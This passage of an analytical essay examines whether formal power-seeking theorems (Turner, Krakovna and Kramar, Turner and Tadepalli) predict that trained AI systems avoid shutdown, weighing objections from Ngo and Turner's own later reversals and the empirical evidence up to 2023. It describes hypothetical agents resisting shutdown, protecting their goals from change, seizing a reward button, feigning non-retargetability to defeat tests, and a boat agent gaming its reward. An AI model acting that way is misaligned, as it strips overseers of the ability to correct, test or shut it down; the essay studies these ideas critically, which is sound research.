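For example, suppose γ is 0.6 and the agent chooses between shutdown and three rooms. Each room is one step away, and the agent can stay there. *V* is then 2.5 for every room. The first row of the table gives a reward function that favours shutdown, and the other rows show the three possible swaps.

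| Reward for shutdown | Rewards for the three rooms | Value of shutting down | Value of the best room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 6, 1, 0 | 2 | 15 |
| 1 | 2, 6, 0 | 1 | 15 |
| 0 | 2, 1, 6 | 0 | 15 |

The swaps affect only unseen states, so Krakovna and Kramar take all four reward functions to fit the agent's training equally well. They complete the proof with a theorem from Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which puts the earlier *k*/(*k* + 1) result in terms of swaps. If *n* swaps each turn a goal that favours shutdown into one that doesn't, and no two produce the same result, then at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of each orbit favours avoiding shutdown, leaving ties aside. The guaranteed share is three quarters with three suitable recurrent states and 99% with 99. Raising γ makes more recurrent states suitable, which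 increases this share.

Krakovna and Kramar make these assumptions, and say they would like future work to relax some of them and to investigate how likely they are to hold:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- The learned goal is a random choice from the training-compatible set, with every member equally likely.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
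- The discount rate is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state back to any training state.

The ban on negative rewards matters because, in this model, an agent stops receiving rewards once it shuts down. Subtracting 10 from every reward can therefore make a large difference, whereas in Turner's models it changes nothing because every path loses the same amount. If every reward is negative and γ is close enough to 1, shutting down is always best, since carrying on means losing reward indefinitely. Developers sometimes give an agent a small penalty for every step so that it finishes quickly, and an agent that learned such a penalty as part of its goal might prefer to shut down.

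The last assumption is that the agent never returns to the states it was trained in. This fits CoinRun, where a level with a moved coin is separate from the levels the agent trained on. It fits the warehouse system less well, because a system that dodges an unusual shutdown order would probably go back to the same shelves and deliveries, where training still constrains its goal. The proof also requires that the agent could not have reached the unseen states from its training states. Otherwise, a swap that puts a large reward on an unseen state might mean that the agent's behaviour in training was no longer optimal, and the new reward function would then not fit the training.

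Within these limits, the result answers part of Thorstad's objection. Designers now matter, because the rewards they choose determine which goals are in the set. If the agent met old ladies in training and always helped them, a goal that favours robbing them in those situations is excluded. Only situations the agent never met remain open, and those are where it's most reasonable to doubt the designers' control. The commenter who had complained about collections of agents also conceded that a random choice is a more reasonable model of how a goal extends to new situations than of how developers choose a reward function, though still not a very realistic one.

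Dreamland remains a problem. If the new state offers access to a large, harmless network of recurrent states, the same swaps favour entering it. If that network also has more suitable states than the rest of the environment, most of the goals that fit the training favour entering it too. The result still depends on comparing one shutdown state with many recurrent ones.

The assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely is the hardest to defend, as CoinRun shows. In the levels with a moved coin, an agent with random rewards for unseen states would probably head for some arbitrary spot. The real agent ran to the end of the level, a simple extension of what it had done before. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" are goals about features, and they assign rewards to seen and unseen states by the same rule. If an agent has learned either goal, the rewards of two unseen states can't be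 swapped while everything else stays the same.

The commenter doubted that the theorem would work the same way if a fixed-size neural network represented the goal, because the range of possible goals would then not grow with the number of states. Elstner thought the proof needed only some inputs that the agent had not seen in training, such as new images, whose rewards could still be swapped. The commenter granted that a version of the theorem might hold for such networks, but pointed out that counting the goals compatible with training doesn't show which kinds are likely if training favours some over others. Belrose and Pope's comparison suggests that training does favour some, since networks would rarely generalise well if every function that fits the data were equally likely to result.

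*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about why AI systems might treat human override as a disadvantage, makes a similar assessment. It describes Krakovna and Kramar's result as analytical, not experimental, and says the result replaces the idealisation that agents are optimal, "rather than discharging it", with the idealisation that their goals are compatible with training.

A defender could drop the assumption of equal odds and argue, as Ngo and colleagues do, that training may favour goals that involve acquiring resources. A system with such a goal would have a reason to avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. Evidence for this argument would have to come from how particular systems generalise, not from the fraction *n*/(*n* + 1).

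## Whether the results hold for agents that are not optimal

The third premise is that the results also hold for agents that are not optimal. Nobody could find an optimal policy for anything as complicated as a warehouse, so a prediction about the warehouse system must apply to an agent that often misses the best option or isn't looking for it.

### Ngo and Turner on optimal policies

Richard Ngo, who later led the work on *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, raised this objection with Turner on an online forum. This was after Turner's first theorems and before the 2021 version, when Turner was still averaging over a single distribution of reward functions. Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents that strongly pursue things like survival. Ngo thought this depended on how the agent develops. He thought Turner was probably right if the agent was already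 highly intelligent and could make long-term plans, but had no goals until it was trained on a random reward function. But he thought an untrained neural network trained the same way would probably get stuck in some mediocre behaviour early on and never form the concept of a goal.

Turner agreed that he had been discussing optimal policies and that the path training takes also matters. Ngo then said that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He gave the example of humans, whose optimal policy for reproductive success would be the best possible arrangement of neurons. People who had it would probably be born knowing a vast amount, so the optimal policy does not help predict what actual people do.

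Ngo's main point was that an optimal policy differs in kind from skill. In a small Markov decision process, the optimal policy is a table with one entry for each state. Ngo compared this table to a cheat sheet, which resembles skill only in very simple cases. A student with a cheat sheet may give the same answers on an easy exam as one who understands the subject, but studying a longer cheat sheet won't tell us how the student who understands the subject would handle a harder exam.

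Turner replied that researchers often use training algorithms that are proven to reach an optimal policy eventually, so they should understand how optimal policies behave. Ngo answered that the proofs don't apply to neural networks, which people use in practice. Turner also compared his work to physicists treating a cow as a sphere, which is wrong in detail but a reasonable place to start. Ngo accepted that simplified models can help, but said that some leave people understanding less, and that Turner had given no reason to think his were helpful. Ngo also didn't think people needed to understand optimal behaviour first. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in StarCraft, but he could still predict that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, would not take over the world.

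In his best reply, Turner said he couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. If an ordinary observer can see that a plan is bad for some goal, a much more capable agent can see it too. People can tell, without calculating any optimal policy, that an agent can achieve most goals better if it isn't shut down. Turner did not think every feature of optimal behaviour carries over to agents that are not optimal. If some convoluted series of actions would make an agent godlike, nearly every optimal policy would include it, but nobody should expect a real system to find it.

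This reply requires a system to be about as good as people at noticing obvious opportunities, which is much less than optimality. But the prediction also requires the system to be able to act on what it notices. Kasparov can prevent the checkmate by moving a piece, while a system that recognises shutdown as bad for its goal may have no workable way to prevent it.

Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that failing to listen to him was a serious error that made Turner's work much less impactful. Turner still thought the theorems had interesting implications for agents that plan with goals of their own.

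### Limited ability without an intelligence explosion

Ngo's objection is most serious when the case for AI risk leaves out an intelligence explosion, because we then can't assume that systems will improve themselves until they are close to optimal. The systems Carlsmith describes outperform the best humans at some important tasks but could still have blind spots and capable rivals. Neither Ngo nor Turner made this connection, and they didn't mention an intelligence explosion in their exchange.

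Limited ability can change the count of reward functions even if the agent always makes the best choice available. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown or try to reach one of three other final states. If the attempt fails, the agent ends up in a fifth state, *caught*, which has its own reward. There are 120 ways to assign the rewards 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the five states, one to each state.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Share of the 120 orderings in which trying is best |
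|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 30% | 55% |

When attempts to resist nearly always fail, the agent is in effect choosing between *off* and *caught*, and half the orderings favour each. The 2021 theorems give no guarantee in the last two rows, because relabelling outcomes cannot turn a certain outcome into a gamble. A system with overwhelming ability would be in the first row, but for other systems the tendency to resist depends on how often resistance works.

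### Retargetability

An agent may also be suboptimal because it doesn't choose the best option. Turner and Tadepalli extended the theorems to many agents of this kind by replacing optimality with a property they call retargetability. They start with any decision procedure that has an adjustable setting θ, which might be a reward function or a simple dial. For a set of outcomes X, *p*(X | θ) is the probability that the procedure leads to an outcome in X when its setting is θ.

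Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as dying now and staying alive. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a single permutation φ such that, for every setting θ,

if *p*(A | θ) > *p*(B | θ), then *p*(A | φθ) < *p*(B | φθ)

In other words, one fixed swap turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. One of the paper's examples is a dial with six positions, where position 1 leads to death and the others to survival. Swapping 1 with 2 turns the only fatal setting into a safe one, so the procedure is retargetable from death to survival. A procedure that chooses death at every setting is not retargetable in this way.

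At least as many settings favour B as favour A, by the same pairing as before. If there are *n* suitable swaps, at least *n* settings favour B for each one that favours A. This is the theorem Krakovna and Kramar used. On the dial, position 1 can swap with any of the other five, so *n* is 5.

To see why the agent needn't be optimal, return to the three final states *candy*, *chocolate* and *hug*, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Consider four agents that can reach any of them:

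- The maximizer chooses the state with the highest reward.
- The noisy agent chooses each state with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward, so it usually prefers better states but sometimes picks worse ones. (The paper calls this Boltzmann rationality.)
- The satisficer chooses at random among the states that are good enough, which here means a reward of at least 2.
- The minimizer chooses the state with the lowest reward.

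The table gives the probability that each agent waits and ends up at *chocolate* or *hug*. Each row covers two of the six orderings, because swapping the rewards of those two states doesn't change that probability.

| Reward for *candy* | Maximizer | Noisy agent | Satisficer | Minimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 0 |

The maximizer, the noisy agent and the minimizer are each more likely to wait in four orderings and more likely to take the candy in two. The satisficer is more likely to wait in two orderings and equally likely to do either in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli give a table with the same pattern for Pac-Man, where the outcomes are a ghost and two kinds of fruit. In the caption, they claim a strict advantage for the fruit in two thirds of the orderings for every agent, but their figures for the satisficer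 show it in only one third. Their theorem still holds, because ties don't count and the satisficer doesn't favour the ghost in any ordering.

Each column in the table averages two thirds because none of the four agents' choices depends on what the states are called. Over all six orderings, each state gets each reward equally often, so each agent chooses each state a third of the time, and two of the three states are reached by choosing *wait*. How well an agent pursues its goal affects which orderings lead it to wait, but not the average.

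The proof is the chain of inequalities given earlier for optimal agents, with *p* in place of V, the highest value available in a set. The chain requires only that V stays the same when the outcomes and rewards are relabelled together, and that it never falls when options are added to the set. The probability that a satisficer or a noisy agent chooses something from a set also has these two properties, as do the corresponding probabilities for many other decision procedures besides optimal choice. As before, the swap of outcomes must leave the agent's full list of options unchanged.

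### Which decision procedures qualify

Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for maximizers, minimizers, noisy agents, satisficers, and agents that draw several options at random and take the best. More generally, it applies to any procedure whose choice depends only on each option's expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This includes an agent that picks the plan whose expected utility is closest to some arbitrary number.

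Satisficing matters because it seems like a natural way to make an AI system less dangerous. Instead of asking for as many paperclips as possible, a designer could ask for any plan that yields at least 100. Turner pointed out that if most of the ways to get 100 paperclips begin with the system gaining a lot of power, a system that chooses among them at random will probably still seek power.

A quantilizer is another design meant to be safer than a maximizer. It ranks the options and draws at random from the top fraction, weighting each option by its probability under a base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result only for a base distribution that treats all options equally, and conjecture that it holds if every option in B is at least as likely as every option in A. Neither the proof nor the conjecture covers the base distributions a cautious designer might prefer. Suppose the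 base distribution gives *off* a probability of 97% and each of three rooms 1%, and the quantilizer draws from the top half. The rooms can fill at most 3 of those 50 percentage points, so the system chooses *off* at least 94% of the time, whatever the rewards are.

Imitation is an exception for a similar reason. A system that copies what people did in its training examples is biased towards those actions, and has no reward function that a designer could permute to direct it towards other outcomes. Turner gave this as a reason to think that imitation might be safer. But many systems learn first by imitation and then from rewards, and the theorem doesn't show how much of the bias remains after the second stage.

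All the agents on the list can bring about whatever outcome they choose, an ability that real systems may lack. The paper compares turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a randomly chosen destination. In Pac-Man, an agent that presses random buttons soon runs into a ghost, while one that picks a final screen at random and plays well enough to reach it will usually have to stay alive for a long time. The theorem covers the second agent. Satisficers and minimizers are therefore not optimal in which outcomes they choose, but they are perfectly competent at achieving them.

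Turner suggested counting only the outcomes that a less competent agent knows how to produce. The result then holds if the power-seeking outcomes the agent knows about contain copies of the others. This is sensible but can weaken the guarantee considerably. In the model with a thousand final states, if the agent knows how to reach only three besides *off*, the guaranteed share of decided orderings in which it avoids *off* falls from 99.9% to 75%. If it knows only how to shut down, it cannot be retargeted to any other outcome.

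The paper's simplest example of a trained agent has five actions with fixed rewards. During training, the agent usually takes the action that has looked best so far, and with probability ε it tries another. After *T* trials, the chance that it has learned to take the best action is at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)*ᵀ*

With ε at 0.1, this guarantee passes 50% after 28 trials and reaches about 92% after 100. Once the agent is very likely to find the best action, swapping two rewards also swaps what it learns. For any one action, at least four fifths of the decided orderings then lead to an agent that usually takes one of the other four. The result describes an actual learning process, but in an environment so small that the agent learns a nearly optimal policy. Ngo's complaint was that nothing guarantees large neural networks will also come close to optimal.

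### Montezuma's Revenge

The paper's longest example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. The game is hard for AI agents because they must take many correct steps before they receive any points. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent would tend to leave the first room, which represents power-seeking in this example because it makes many more outcomes possible.

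The designer must be choosing among long-term outcomes for retargetability to support a prediction of survival. Suppose the agent has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the designer's setting assigns a reward to each move, climbing down is best in only a fifth of the orderings, so most settings lead to death. If the setting instead assigns rewards to the situations the agent might end up in, most settings favour climbing down, because nearly all of those situations require the agent to be alive.

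In the first version of the long-term problem, the reward depends on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps, and any screen can have any reward. Some screens, such as those showing a different room or an item from elsewhere, can appear only if the agent has left the first room. If there are *n* times as many of these as other screens, an agent that maximizes this reward leaves the room in at least *n* orderings for each one in which it stays. The paper gives no figure for *n*. If *n* were 100, the agent would leave in at least about 99% of the decided orderings. Comparing screens understates how often the agent leaves, because it can also leave the room and come back.

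In the more realistic version, each kind of item has a weight, and the agent gets the total for the items it holds at the end. An agent that never leaves the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while one that leaves can finish with a sword, a torch or an amulet. Exchanging the weight of the key with each of the other three weights shows that a maximizer leaves in at least three quarters of the decided orderings. This is much less than one might expect from the number of screens, because only four weights can be exchanged.

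So far, the argument concerns agents that maximize reward. To connect it to reinforcement learning, Turner and Tadepalli consider an algorithm that can explore three rooms beyond the first, which contain a sword. Suppose the reward gives a key a weight of 5 and a sword a weight of 2, and the trained agent stays in the first room with the key. If the designer swaps the weights, an agent that knows how to get the sword will leave, because the sword is now worth more. The algorithm is therefore retargetable away from the first room.

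This argument makes several assumptions about training:

- The algorithm explores the rooms well enough to find the sword and learn how to get it.
- It then trains an agent that goes for the more valuable item.
- Every weight is positive, and no two are equal.

The second assumption still requires some of the optimality that the theorem was supposed to remove. The agent doesn't need to find the best policy in the game, but it must choose well among the outcomes that training has discovered. The third assumption excludes the case where every item is worth nothing. An agent trained without any reward signal would tend to stay in the first room, and swapping the items' rewards would change nothing because they are all zero.

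The example also shows how retargetability can fail. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero on the game in published tests, so it must never have picked up the first key. Because it never received a reward for any item, changing what the items are worth could not have changed what it learned. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that DQN is not retargetable away from the first room. They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, to be much more retargetable because it finds distant rooms and records how to return to them.

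"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" includes no experiments that test these claims. It has proofs for the maximizers and for the small learning problem with five actions. It infers DQN's failure from a score that other researchers reported, and it describes its expectation about Go-Explore as probable. Researchers could run a fairly simple experiment by training several algorithms under every ordering of the item weights and recording how often the agents left the first room. If the theory is right, better explorers should leave under a larger share of the orderings.

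Turner proposed tests of this kind for simulated environments in general. He used *Minecraft* to illustrate the pattern he expected, although his theorems didn't strictly apply to it. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for ending up in a particular part of an enormous map. A poorly trained agent would wander around near its starting point whichever part carried the reward. A well-trained one would often begin by taming a horse and finding the Nether, a separate region where each block travelled counts for eight in the main world. Most destinations are far away, so these preparations would help the agent reach nearly all of them. Turner also noted that a sufficiently capable agent could undermine such tests by pretending not to be retargetable.

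Generalizing from the game, Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable, because people value an algorithm for being able to train agents for many different tasks. In their view, the agents of 2022 couldn't learn behaviour as complicated as resisting shutdown, which is why they didn't do it.

If this is right, it removes part of the problem posed by limited ability. A system far from optimal could still show the tendency if it were good enough to find outcomes that require power and to reach them when its goal favours them. Systems that outperform the best human strategists or hackers could well meet that standard without an intelligence explosion. Whether they do would depend on the situation, since a system might be able to get around one company's safeguards but not another's.

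### When developers choose the setting

The theorem concerns the share of possible settings of θ that lead to power-seeking, but in real training somebody chooses θ, so the objection to the earlier count of reward functions applies here too. The two-thirds average in each agent's column shows the problem, since it came from giving every ordering equal weight and would have been the same for an agent that tried to do as badly as possible. Removing the optimality assumption makes the theorem much more general, but it also makes it even more obvious that the conclusion depends on counting the possible settings.

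Retargetability also helps developers, because a training process that didn't respond to their choices would be harder to control. For example, if they want a warehouse system to accept shutdown and can give *off* the highest reward, a highly retargetable training process will produce a system that accepts it. Retargetability becomes dangerous when developers choose a setting whose consequences they don't understand.

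Turner later argued, roughly, that the more ways there are to get a setting wrong, the more likely it is that designers have got it wrong. He concluded that people must either know exactly what they are doing or use processes that are hard to misdirect. Suppose developers make *off* the best outcome 95% of the time, and the rewards end up in a random order the other 5%. With three alternatives to *off*, the chance that the system prefers to avoid shutdown is 3.75%. With 999 alternatives, it is just under 5%. Adding more options can't raise the risk above the developers' error rate, and the theorem has no bearing on what that rate is.

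Errors also don't usually produce a random order. A developer who makes a mistake will probably end up with a reward function close to the intended one, such as one that counts a delivery twice or forgets to penalise damage. Some of these small mistakes could make avoiding shutdown worthwhile, but finding out how many would require studying the mistakes people make.

Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that people will build misaligned systems that seek power over the world. They list cases where the results would not apply or would not be worrying, including systems whose decisions aren't retargetable and systems that share human interests. For example, people might want a robotic mapmaker to protect itself from deactivation. They also say they don't yet see how to apply their main theorem to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly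 observe.

Their prediction about advanced AI depends on a further step, which they label as speculation. A highly capable trained system may pursue goals represented inside it, and they think different reward functions would produce different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Developers could redirect the system's long-term aims by changing its reward only if this is right. In the *Montezuma's Revenge* example, swapping the weights of the key and the sword has to change what the agent is trying to get, not just which movements it has learned to repeat.

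## Whether trained systems have the goals the theorems assume

The fourth premise is that trained systems have goals of the kind the theorems describe. In the theorems, an agent's reward function is its goal by definition. Developers also use reward functions to train neural networks, but nothing guarantees that the trained network will pursue the reward. In 2021, Turner and colleagues expected future work to extend their theory from optimal policies to the policies that real systems learn. By 2022, Turner had come to think that reward plays a very different role in training than in the theorems.

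### How reward changes a network

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't usually produce agents whose main aim is to get reward. He sees a reward function as a schedule for strengthening some of a network's tendencies and weakening others, and thinks it is a mistake to read it as a ranking of how good outcomes are.

Turner's first example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to that bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Those thoughts were about friends and pizza, so the person becomes more likely to go out for pizza again. Someone who had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be might instead come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner considers this possible but sees no reason to expect it by default.

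REINFORCE, one of the learning methods the essay covers, is simple enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and goes on to collect a total reward of *G*. The method then changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · *G* · ∇log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network chooses *a* in *s*, and α is a small number that sets the step size. The last term gives the direction of change that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. Reward appears only as a multiplier that determines how strongly training reinforces what the agent has just done.

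Suppose an agent at *start* is equally likely to go to *candy* or *wait*. It has one adjustable score for each action, chooses each action with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of that action's score, and learns with α at 0.4. On its first try, it happens to go to *candy*.

| Total reward collected | Chance of taking the candy next time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |

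The rewards for *chocolate* and *hug* don't affect these figures, because the agent hasn't visited either state. If it never visits them during training, swapping their rewards produces exactly the same network, given the same random choices in training. In the theorems, the swap produces a different reward function with a different optimal policy.

As Turner had told Ngo, some learning methods are guaranteed to find an optimal policy eventually. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table of estimates of how good each state is and repeatedly updates each entry from the entries for neighbouring states. A high reward in a distant state therefore raises the estimates all the way back to the agent's current state. Turner writes that if people learned like this, an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world would make them addicts, because after enough updates they would set off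 to take it.

The guarantee depends on conditions that real learners don't meet. An AI system that tried every action at least once in the real world would soon destroy itself, so no sensible training process explores that thoroughly. Turner concludes that we can't infer from the guarantee whether a real system will pursue its reward.

### Goals other than reward

Training favours agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that such agents need not want reward, just as evolution favoured organisms that left many descendants without producing people who care above all about leaving descendants. Training favours anything that reliably goes along with reward as strongly as it favours getting reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. Krakovna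 and Kramar allow for such differences in their set of training-compatible goals.

In Turner's main example, a person trains an AI system to put away trash, pressing a reward button each time it does so. Suppose the system works out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its tendency to do so again and would put away less trash in future. A system that cares about putting trash away therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

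Turner says this reasoning holds for most goals a system might have learned, because of instrumental convergence. His argument against reward-seeking thus relies on an aim on Bostrom's list, keeping one's goals intact. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, added that the system would probably want control of the button so that nobody could change its values in ways it didn't endorse. Pope called this convergent power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. So even if Turner is right about reward, a trained system could still seek power for the sake of whatever it does care about.

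Turner has since narrowed the essay. In November 2022, he withdrew a claim about exactly what reward strengthens, because it wasn't true in general. In September 2023, he added that the essay is about methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the environment. He had said from the start that he hadn't analysed language models trained first on text and then with reinforcement learning.

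Turner originally expected an agent to develop other concerns before it had any concept of reward, as people come to love their friends and hobbies long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner has dropped this part of the argument and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

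One critic says that Turner's essay applies only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, and that both humans and language models do optimize for reward. Another researcher had reached a similar view before Turner, but thought he put it far too strongly and overestimated how many people were making the mistake. Turner accepts that some people strongly value the feeling of reward, which he considers the best evidence that a trained system might do the same.

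### What remains of the theorems

None of this affects the proofs. In the theorems, *R* can be any assignment of numbers to states, whether it came from a programmer, a training process or evolution, as long as the agent acts to collect as much reward as possible. Turner's argument removes the assumption that the reward function developers write down is also the one the trained system acts on.

In May 2023, he added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the post where he had first explained the theorems to a wide audience. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He said it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do and expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed his essay on reward. He was kinder to his later paper with Tadepalli,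 which he said moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically.

By 2024, he no longer made that exception. He described himself as something of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments, since he had written two papers on them. He also said he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he thought of reinforcement learning as a way to make reward maximizers.

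In his concession to Ngo, Turner kept one use for the theorems. They could apply to the internal goals of a system that plans by imagining possible futures, describing them in its own terms and scoring them by its own standard.

For example, suppose the warehouse system's internal model distinguishes four possible futures, in which it is switched off, runs the north depot, runs the south depot or runs both. If it always picks the future with the highest score and there are no ties, it picks being switched off in a quarter of the possible orderings. This holds even if the scores have nothing to do with the reward the developers used.

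Such a goal must also extend beyond the moment of shutdown. Say the system makes one delivery per time step and cares only about today's 100 deliveries. An order to shut down after the 90th delivery costs it ten deliveries, and an order after the 100th costs it nothing. If its goal is open-ended and its discount rate is 0.99, the deliveries still to come are worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) = 99

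deliveries made now. The system always has that much to lose, however many deliveries it has already made. The theorems' results about avoiding shutdown mostly concern agents of this second kind.

A system might also do well in training without scoring futures at all. In the exchange about optimal policies, Ngo pointed out that the goals agents learn may be very different from the reward functions people could write. He gave a hypothetical in which neural networks are very good at learning to follow rules and very bad at learning to plan for outcomes. Agents trained on almost any reward function would then perform well without developing a reason to seek power. Turner agreed that the point mattered and said that predictions should account for the kinds of solution a training method tends to find.

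Any rule-follower can be described as maximizing something. If every state has a reward of zero, for instance, every policy is optimal, so this reward function fits any behaviour. Premise 4 therefore requires more than a reward function that fits the system's behaviour. The goal must explain what the system does in situations it hasn't met before, including ones where pursuing the goal requires an unfamiliar action.

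Turner later made a similar argument against people who say that plans themselves are dangerous, whatever kind of system chooses them. He argued that instrumental convergence depends on what he calls AI psychology, meaning anything that affects how a system works out its next action, including its goals, habits and methods of search. He separates instrumental convergence from a claim about what happens when a system succeeds at something very hard, such as a major scientific advance. Most plans that would achieve such an advance might require a great deal of equipment and influence, but whether a particular system would choose one of them still depends on how it makes choices.

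It is fair to call the theorems "practically irrelevant" if someone uses them to predict behaviour directly from a training reward. The phrase seems too harsh where there is independent evidence that a system plans towards long-term goals of its own, because the theorems at least describe that kind of agent. But they still count possible goals without showing which ones training tends to produce, so the objections to premise 2 also apply to internal goals.

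### Turner's broader criticism and the replies

In 2024, Turner extended his criticism to much of the case for AI risk. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that he didn't find it plausible that developers could end up with a schemer just by scaling up networks and training them on text and, lightly, on human feedback. He traced part of the worry to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which describes reinforcement learning as typically creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. Turner called this nonsense. He said that in the most useful modern methods, reward controls the size of the updates to a network, and that training on human feedback had become one of the best tools for getting AI systems to behave well.

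He objected to making laws as if ordinary training were likely to produce systems that seek power on their own. He still worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large-scale projects, about competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, and about misuse by governments. He supported testing models for scheming, and taking decisive action if anyone observed a system seeking power on its own.

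One commenter asked about a kind of training that Turner had left out, in which developers train capable systems that use long chains of internal reasoning. The training would run for an extremely long time, in rich environments that reward outcomes, until the systems learned to pursue specific outcomes in many different circumstances. The commenter thought many people who worry about deceptive AI have something like this in mind.

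This is a strong reply on premise 4. Training of that kind would favour systems that plan and adapt their plans to new obstacles. Turner's disclaimers excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous, so he and the commenter may not have disagreed about them. Since 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning with tasks whose outcomes they can check, which makes the commenter's example more relevant than it was at the time. But such a system wouldn't necessarily value outcomes that come long after its task is over.

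Another reply concerned the counting argument that there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* objected that Turner had attacked a version that people associated with counting arguments don't endorse, in which one counts functions (the ways a network could map inputs to outputs). Evan Hubinger, one of those people, agreed that counting functions is invalid but said he had meant to count settings of a network's parameters, or to weight possible programs by their simplicity.

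Counting parameter settings is an improvement on counting functions, because many settings can produce the same function, and training may be more likely to find a function that more settings produce. Turner acknowledged some evidence for this, but he and Hubinger agreed that nobody understands the parameter space well enough to do the count. Such a count would also be a different argument from the theorems', which permutes rewards among states and doesn't involve a network's parameters.

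A critic of Turner's attack on Bostrom made a more technical objection, pointing out that Bostrom had described algorithms that gradually learn an evaluation function, an estimate of how much reward the agent can expect from each state or action. Besides reinforcing what the agent has done, these algorithms estimate how an action will affect all future reward, which brings them closer to maximizing it. The critic thought that DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment, was a better guide to future AI than the methods developers use to fine-tune chatbots.

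In his 2022 essay, Turner said that he began with methods that use no model of the environment but thought the main lessons applied more widely. He also expected the choice of method to substantially affect which values an agent develops. The critic's systems estimate the value of states and choose actions accordingly, so they are more like the agents in the theorems. If such systems become the main route to advanced AI, premise 4 will be easier to defend.

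### Evidence up to 2023

Whether trained systems have such goals is partly an empirical question. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, examined the published evidence, built a database of examples and interviewed six AI researchers. All six worked on existential risk, and none was a sceptic. She found a relatively strong theoretical case that sufficiently capable and goal-directed systems would seek power, but weak evidence that any system had done so. She then knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power because its goals were misaligned.

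Her theoretical case included the theorems of Turner and his colleagues and the result by Krakovna and Kramar. But the conclusion of that case applies only to systems that are already goal-directed, so the theorems can't also be evidence that trained systems are goal-directed. Krakovna, one of the researchers she interviewed, considered the evidence for goal-directedness weaker than the evidence for other parts of the argument, and suspected that the systems of the time weren't goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking.

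There was much better evidence that systems exploit flaws in the tasks people set them. OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to go round in circles, crashing repeatedly and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. Hadshar counts this as specification gaming, or satisfying the literal terms of an objective without achieving what its designer intended.

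The boat could learn to circle without a goal of the kind the theorems assume, because training directly rewarded circling. Turner warns against treating such cases as small versions of a future system that decides on its own to seize its reward signal, because training would never have rewarded that system for seizing it.

Hadshar also cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave reinforcement learning agents flawed objectives. The more capable agents departed further from what the designers had intended, and in some cases the change was very sudden. This counts somewhat against Turner, since it suggests that better training can bring behaviour closer to the maximum of the reward function as written. But the agents were doing the tasks they had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show what they would want in a new situation.

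The CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level was in a new situation, and it looks like a better example of a learned goal. But Hadshar points out that such experiments show only how an agent behaves, and researchers can't yet tell what goal, if any, produces the behaviour. Krakovna conceded this, even though her own theorem with Kramar assumes that the agent has learned a goal. She said of the examples known in 2023 that "we can't actually say that it has learned a goal" and that a system might just be following the wrong heuristic.

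OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which Carlsmith cited, raises the same difficulty. When the hiders began locking away the ramps, doing so already directly helped them win, so training could reinforce it like any other successful move. A planner that valued its options would be expected to collect objects in advance in case they became useful, but the agents didn't do this. This isn't strong evidence against power-seeking in more capable systems, which might plan further ahead.

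### Language models

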